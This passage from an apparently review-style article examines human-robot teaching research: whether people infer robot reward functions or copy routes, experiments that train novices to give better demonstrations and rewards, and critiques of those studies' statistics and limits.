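These effects are small, and the final belief also reflects what the simulated teacher taught. During people's own turns, elaborate statements still led to more improvement than no statements (p = .038), but not significantly more than simple ones (p = .476). So it isn't clear that people taught better because the robot had modeled their beliefs about it. People rated how much they thought the robot had learned about each object, but the paper gives no results for these ratings, so it doesn't show whether the statements corrected people's beliefs as the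 model assumes.

### Do people infer rewards or copy routes?

The systems that teach people a robot's reward function all assume that people learn roughly as IRL algorithms do, although some allow for inexact reasoning. The best evidence for this assumption is that it predicts which tests people find hard. Suppose the robot's penalty for crossing mud is equal to 3.5 steps, and a learner thinks it could be anything from 0 to 10. If the learner has to predict whether the robot will take three extra steps to avoid mud, any penalty above 3, or 70 per cent of the range, gives the right answer. If the route also includes a second patch that takes four extra steps to avoid, only penalties between 3 and 4, or 10 per cent of the range, give the right answer.

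In 2021, Lee and colleagues measured a test's difficulty by how small this range is. In 2022, they counted only the part of it that overlaps with what the person probably believes after the lesson. Both measures worked well, and people were less confident on the harder tests.

| Study | Easy tests correct | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 89% | 68% | 36% |
| 2022 | 86% | 71% | 40% |

However, people who merely copied the demonstrated routes might produce the same pattern. On hard tests, a small change to the map can change the best route, so a remembered route is more likely to be wrong.

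People's explanations give more direct evidence. In the 2021 study, two coders sorted participants' comments and found 25 to 27 that sounded like reasoning about rewards, compared with 7 to 9 that sounded like imitation. Narayan required explanations from some participants and collected 363. Of the 25 people who gave them, 15 mostly reasoned about rewards and two mostly imitated. Those who reasoned about rewards generally did better on the final tests, but the groups were too small for a reliable comparison. The instructions had also told people which features affected the score, which may have encouraged them to reason about rewards.

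People's behavior looks more like copying. In the 2021 study, they did best on hard tests after watching only highly informative demonstrations, which resemble those tests. On easier tests, they did slightly better after watching a mixture. Viewers in Huang and colleagues' study expected the car to repeat the one strategy they had seen, although the same reward function could lead it to merge in front of one car and behind another. The researchers suggest that people may first guess the strategy and then work out the details.

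Lee's thesis also reports that people in the 2024 study guessed the weight of every feature at the end of each task. Only 54 per cent of the guesses correctly identified which weights were positive and which were negative. The figure was 57 per cent with the full system and 53 per cent with demonstrations alone, a much smaller difference than the one in regret. People may have learned the size of the trade-offs without being able to put them into numbers, or they may have become better at predicting the robot's routes without learning much about its reward function.

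## Training people to give better demonstrations

People who teach robots also have to guess how their learner works, and most have never seen what a learning algorithm does with a demonstration. Researchers have measured how far untrained teachers' demonstrations fall short of the best possible ones and tried to train the teachers to do better.

### Choosing where to start

Cakmak and Lopes gave 80 online workers the four navigation tasks they had used to test their algorithm for selecting demonstrations. Each worker taught one task to a robot bound for another planet. Workers clicked on a starting square, the program drew the best route from there, and they decided whether to submit it. They could not take a wrong turn or a deliberate detour, so the experiment measured only how well they chose starting points.

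Half the participants read only that they should choose the most informative paths. The other half read an explanation that an informative path includes every type of terrain and shows which way to go where other routes are nearly as good. The explanation was the same for all four tasks. In both groups, the best teacher would win $4.

Of the 40 people who had the explanation, 17 found an optimal lesson, compared with 5 of the 40 who did not have it. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred experiments. The table shows how much of the range of possible reward functions the average lesson did not rule out.

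| Task | Without explanation | With explanation | Best possible lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two terrains, equally costly | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Two terrains, one ten times as costly | 54% | 30% | 0.06% |
| Two goals, equally valuable | 23% | 11% | 3.5% |
| Two goals, one twice as valuable | 39% | 24% | 2.7% |

The explanation closed between 17 and 62 per cent of the gap between untrained teachers and the best lesson. With ten people in each group, only the difference in the second task is statistically significant. (The paper's text names the third task instead, but its own table gives p = .07 there.)

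Some people assumed the longest path would teach the most, although a long path may never pass a point where the choice is close. Others started right next to the goal or gave too few demonstrations. One participant who was not given the explanation said they tried to include as many crossroads as possible, which is similar to what the algorithm does.

*How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstrations?* (2023) later gave this kind of advice visually. It used augmented reality, which overlays computer graphics on a view of the real world, to direct 24 novices towards the parts of the workspace where uncertainty about the task was highest.

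### Correcting each movement

Choosing a good starting point is only part of the job when people also have to produce the movements. Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024), in *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, used machine teaching to correct the movements themselves. Their robot arm learned a policy by a form of linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of features to the actions people demonstrate. If $\theta$ is the correct list of weights and $\tilde{\theta}$ is the list the robot learns, then, ignoring a small correction term in the regression, the error has an upper limit:

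$$\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta \rVert \;\le\; \lVert (\Phi^\top \Phi + \lambda I)^{-1} \Phi^\top \rVert \times \lVert u - \bar{u} \rVert$$

Here $\Phi$ describes the positions from which teachers demonstrate, $\lambda$ is a constant that stabilises the regression, $u$ lists the actions they choose and $\bar{u}$ lists the ideal ones. The researchers picked the positions, which fixed the first factor, so teachers could reduce only the second, the distance between their actions and the ideal ones. For guidance, they therefore saw two arrows on a screen after each demonstration, one for the action they had chosen and one for the ideal action.

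The researchers ran one experiment with a simulated arm and another with a physical one, each with 32 new participants. Everyone first taught two skills, reaching a point and reaching a line, without guidance. They then taught the first skill eight more times, with only half of them seeing the ideal arrows. Finally, everyone taught both skills again without guidance.

| Reduction in the robot's error, guided group | Simulated arm | Physical arm |
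|---|---|---|
| First skill, last round with guidance | 69% | 88% |
| First skill, after guidance ended | 51% | 76% |
| Second skill, never guided | 50% | 77% |

The paper's headline improvement of 78.83 per cent is the average of the first row, which was measured while people could still see the correct answers. The second row is a better measure of what they had learned. The 76 per cent figure isn't in the paper but follows from its other numbers. The control groups improved little or not at all.

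The ideal actions in this study were partly arbitrary. For the physical arm, the correct movement was always one fifth of the remaining distance to the target. Novices in both groups began by drawing long arrows pointing at the target, and most people in the control group then adjusted the direction but not the length. They had no way of knowing that the researchers wanted a fifth. The second skill used the same fraction, so anyone who had learned to draw short arrows would have done better on both. The training did transfer to the second skill, but the two skills are closely related, and the final tests came in the same session as the training.

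### Teaching with rewards instead of movements

Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, applied the same approach to a robot that learns by reinforcement. The paper calls its lessons demonstrations, but the 20 participants did not perform the task. They saw eight pairs of positions and movements and used a slider to say how good each movement was. In the first skill, reaching a point, the correct reward was

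$$j = -0.01\,(d^2 + m^2)$$

where $d$ is the arm's distance from the target and $m$ is the length of its movement, both in millimetres. Suppose the arm is 30 mm away. If it moves 30 mm straight to the target, the correct reward is −18. If it moves 30 mm in the opposite direction, the correct reward is also −18. The learning algorithm works out for itself that the first movement leads to a better position, where later rewards will be higher. A person who rewards the first movement and punishes the second is counting this benefit twice.

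Ten people received guidance in five stages. In the first four, they learned in turn that equal distances should get equal rewards, that direction doesn't matter, how the reward changes with distance, and how it changes with the length of the movement. In the fifth, they practised on random cases. The other ten went through the same stages without seeing the correct rewards.

After training, the guided group's rewards for the first skill were 83 per cent closer to the correct ones, and the robot's paths were 89 per cent closer to the ideal path (p = .013). For the second skill, reaching a line, their rewards were 64 per cent closer. The robot's paths improved by 70 per cent on average, but this could easily have been due to chance (p = .27), although the paper's abstract presents it as a finding. Sun and colleagues suggest that several policies earn the same total reward in this skill, so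 better rewards may not produce the expected path. The control group showed no significant change.

The p-values for the rewards also look too small. The paper reports values as low as $10^{-13}$, which a rank test on ten people cannot produce. The researchers seem to have treated the 80 rewards as independent observations, although each person contributed eight.

### When every demonstration succeeds

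The most recent of these studies has the largest effects and the strictest test of whether they last. Sun and colleagues found in their 2026 simulations that consistent demonstrations taught a robot best, then tried to train people to give them.

Twenty novices wore a headset and moved real objects by hand while keeping their fingertips aligned with a virtual gripper. Everyone first gave 30 demonstrations of lifting a prism and 30 of lifting a cube, then practised with the prism 90 times. For a randomly chosen half, the headset showed a corridor for the hand to follow, the correct gripper angle and a bar that turned red when they moved too fast. The other half practised the same amount without these cues.

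The researchers then removed the cues, collected new demonstrations from everyone and trained a separate robot policy on each person's set. They tested each policy 10 times on a physical robot, or 20 times in the obstacle task.

| Robot's success rate | Guided, before | Guided, after | Unguided, before | Unguided, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting the prism | 14% | 75% | 17% | 15% |
| Lifting the cube | 22% | 91% | 22% | 25% |
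| Putting two objects in a bowl, in order | – | 55% | – | 0% |
| Grasping around an obstacle, two months later | – | 49% | – | 25% |
| Grasping five kinds of fruit, two months later | – | 85% | – | 46% |

The paper reports a gap of 63 percentage points between the groups on block manipulation after training, which is the average of 60 points for the prism and 66 for the cube. The participants had no access to the equipment in the two months before the last two tests and received no reminder of what they had learned.

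Before training any policy, the researchers replayed the demonstrations on the robot and confirmed that all of them completed the task. Both groups of teachers would therefore have scored equally on task completion, but robots trained on the unguided group's demonstrations lifted the prism 15 per cent of the time.

The training made people's movements more uniform. In the guided group, the typical difference in gripper angle between one person's demonstrations of the prism task fell from 19 degrees to 4, while in the unguided group it stayed at about 21. People could still teach more than one solution. In the obstacle task, the researchers asked for 30 demonstrations on each side of the obstacle, and the robots used both routes. Robots taught by the guided group succeeded more often on each route.

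Another ten novices used a different headset system, which warned them about problems such as collisions and excessive speed while they recorded their demonstrations. Their robots succeeded 20 per cent of the time with the prism, 27 per cent with the cube and never with the two objects. The warnings covered whether the robot could carry out a movement, but not whether the movement matched the previous one. The comparison doesn't show whether training beforehand is better than help during recording, because the two groups also received different information.

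Nobody told the unguided group to do the task the same way every time, so this cheaper alternative to the headset remains untested. Cakmak and Lopes improved people's choices with a few written sentences, and a sentence about consistency might have achieved part of what the headset did.

### Why people adapt to a robot they misunderstand

Unguided practice barely helped in any of these experiments, even in the 2024 one, where everyone saw the robot perform what it had learned after each phase. Teachers can see from a failed attempt that something is wrong, but not which demonstrations caused it, so they guess, using their own ideas about how the robot learns.

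Some of these ideas come from *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), which collected 816 comments from people watching two simulated robots learn. In *Grounding Insight* (2026), Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens analysed the comments and found that people often took exploration for aimlessness or thought the robot wasn't learning at all. They seemed to judge learning by visible success. This can be a reasonable guide, since in the original study people's ratings of which robot was learning faster followed the rewards the robots actually earned.

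Early in training, a robot may learn something without behaving differently. Take a cleaning robot that learns by trial and error, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95, as in Hilpert and colleagues' simulation. The first time it reaches the exit, which is worth 1 point, it raises its estimate for the final step from 0 to 0.1. On the next successful trip by the same route, it raises its estimate for the step before that by only $0.1 \times 0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.0095$. Each such trip updates the estimates only one step further back from the exit, so a robot far from the exit still wanders.

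Hilpert and colleagues propose that robots display a signal when their estimates are changing. The signal is the average size of the last five prediction errors. On that first arrival the error is 1, so the signal rises to 0.2 if the previous four errors were zero. They have tested it only in simulation and don't yet know whether it would help a teacher.

A robot's visible behaviour also affects how people demonstrate. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) compared 20 earlier studies by how often the robot updated what it knew and how often it appeared to. In three of them, the robot was not learning from the interaction, but its gaze or scripted responses suggested that it was. People still exaggerated their actions and changed their timing to help it, which was reasonable given what they could see.

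The same tendency can be useful. In one study that Dallas and colleagues describe, a robot moved to a new position between demonstrations, although it learned only after the session ended. People who taught this robot cared more about varying their demonstrations than people whose robot stayed still. The robot that moved also learned better. Dallas and colleagues chose their papers from the reference list of a single review, so the patterns they report are more suggestions for experiments than established results.

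A teacher may not choose to demonstrate at all. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two robots at early, middle and late stages of learning and asked how they would help. Some of the 204 answers described demonstrations, but in others people offered praise, corrections or facts about the room, and some people would have left the robot alone. Many wanted to change the robot or the task, for instance by adding a sensor or removing some of the vases it kept breaking.

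People decided whether to step in by comparing the robot's behaviour with the task and with its past performance, and by judging whether a mistake looked like a habit or an accident. If a robot accepts only one kind of input, they have to express all of these judgments through that input. Hilpert and colleagues cite research in which people used rewards to communicate what they wanted, which would explain why participants in the 2025 study had to be taught to ignore direction. However, the 34 people never interacted with a robot, so their answers show what they would like to do, not how they would adapt in practice.

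### Good advice for one learner can be bad for another

Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm learns by ruling out reward functions, so they told people to seek out revealing situations. Sun and colleagues trained people to repeat one clean movement because their robot learns by copying. Someone who repeated one movement for Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm might give 30 demonstrations that all rule out the same reward functions.

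The best demonstrations can differ even between two imitation learners. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) had 18 novices steer a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. Some saw the hand's real shape, and others saw only dots and cubes at its joints and fingertips. People who saw the thumb and index finger highlighted succeeded most often, in 441 of 600 attempts, compared with 320 for people who saw the real hand.

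The researchers then trained two kinds of policy on equal numbers of successful demonstrations. The most successful group's demonstrations were the worst of the three novice sets for a policy that observed the scene as a cloud of points, with the robot succeeding 46 per cent of the time. They were the best for a policy that observed the same joints and fingertips as the operators, at 57 per cent, but led by only one percentage point. Each group had six people, so the exact order could change in a larger study. Still, a teacher's own success rate again did not predict how much the robot learned.

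The training studies have similar limits. The 2025 and 2026 experiments had ten people per group. All three studies came from one laboratory and tested simple reaching, grasping and placing. Each used guidance built for a single learning algorithm, and experts had to know the right answer before they could display it. None trained people to choose actions that reveal a reward function to an IRL learner, which participants in the tile game did without training. Cakmak and Lopes came closest, but their program chose the actions.

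Instead of training teachers, designers can discard their weaker demonstrations. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that a pretrained robot model learned to open a microwave better after the researchers removed 40 per cent of each user's demonstrations. However, filtering can only select from what people have already recorded. In Cakmak and Lopes's second task, 16 of the 20 teachers never submitted the most informative route, so a filter could not have recovered it from their demonstrations.
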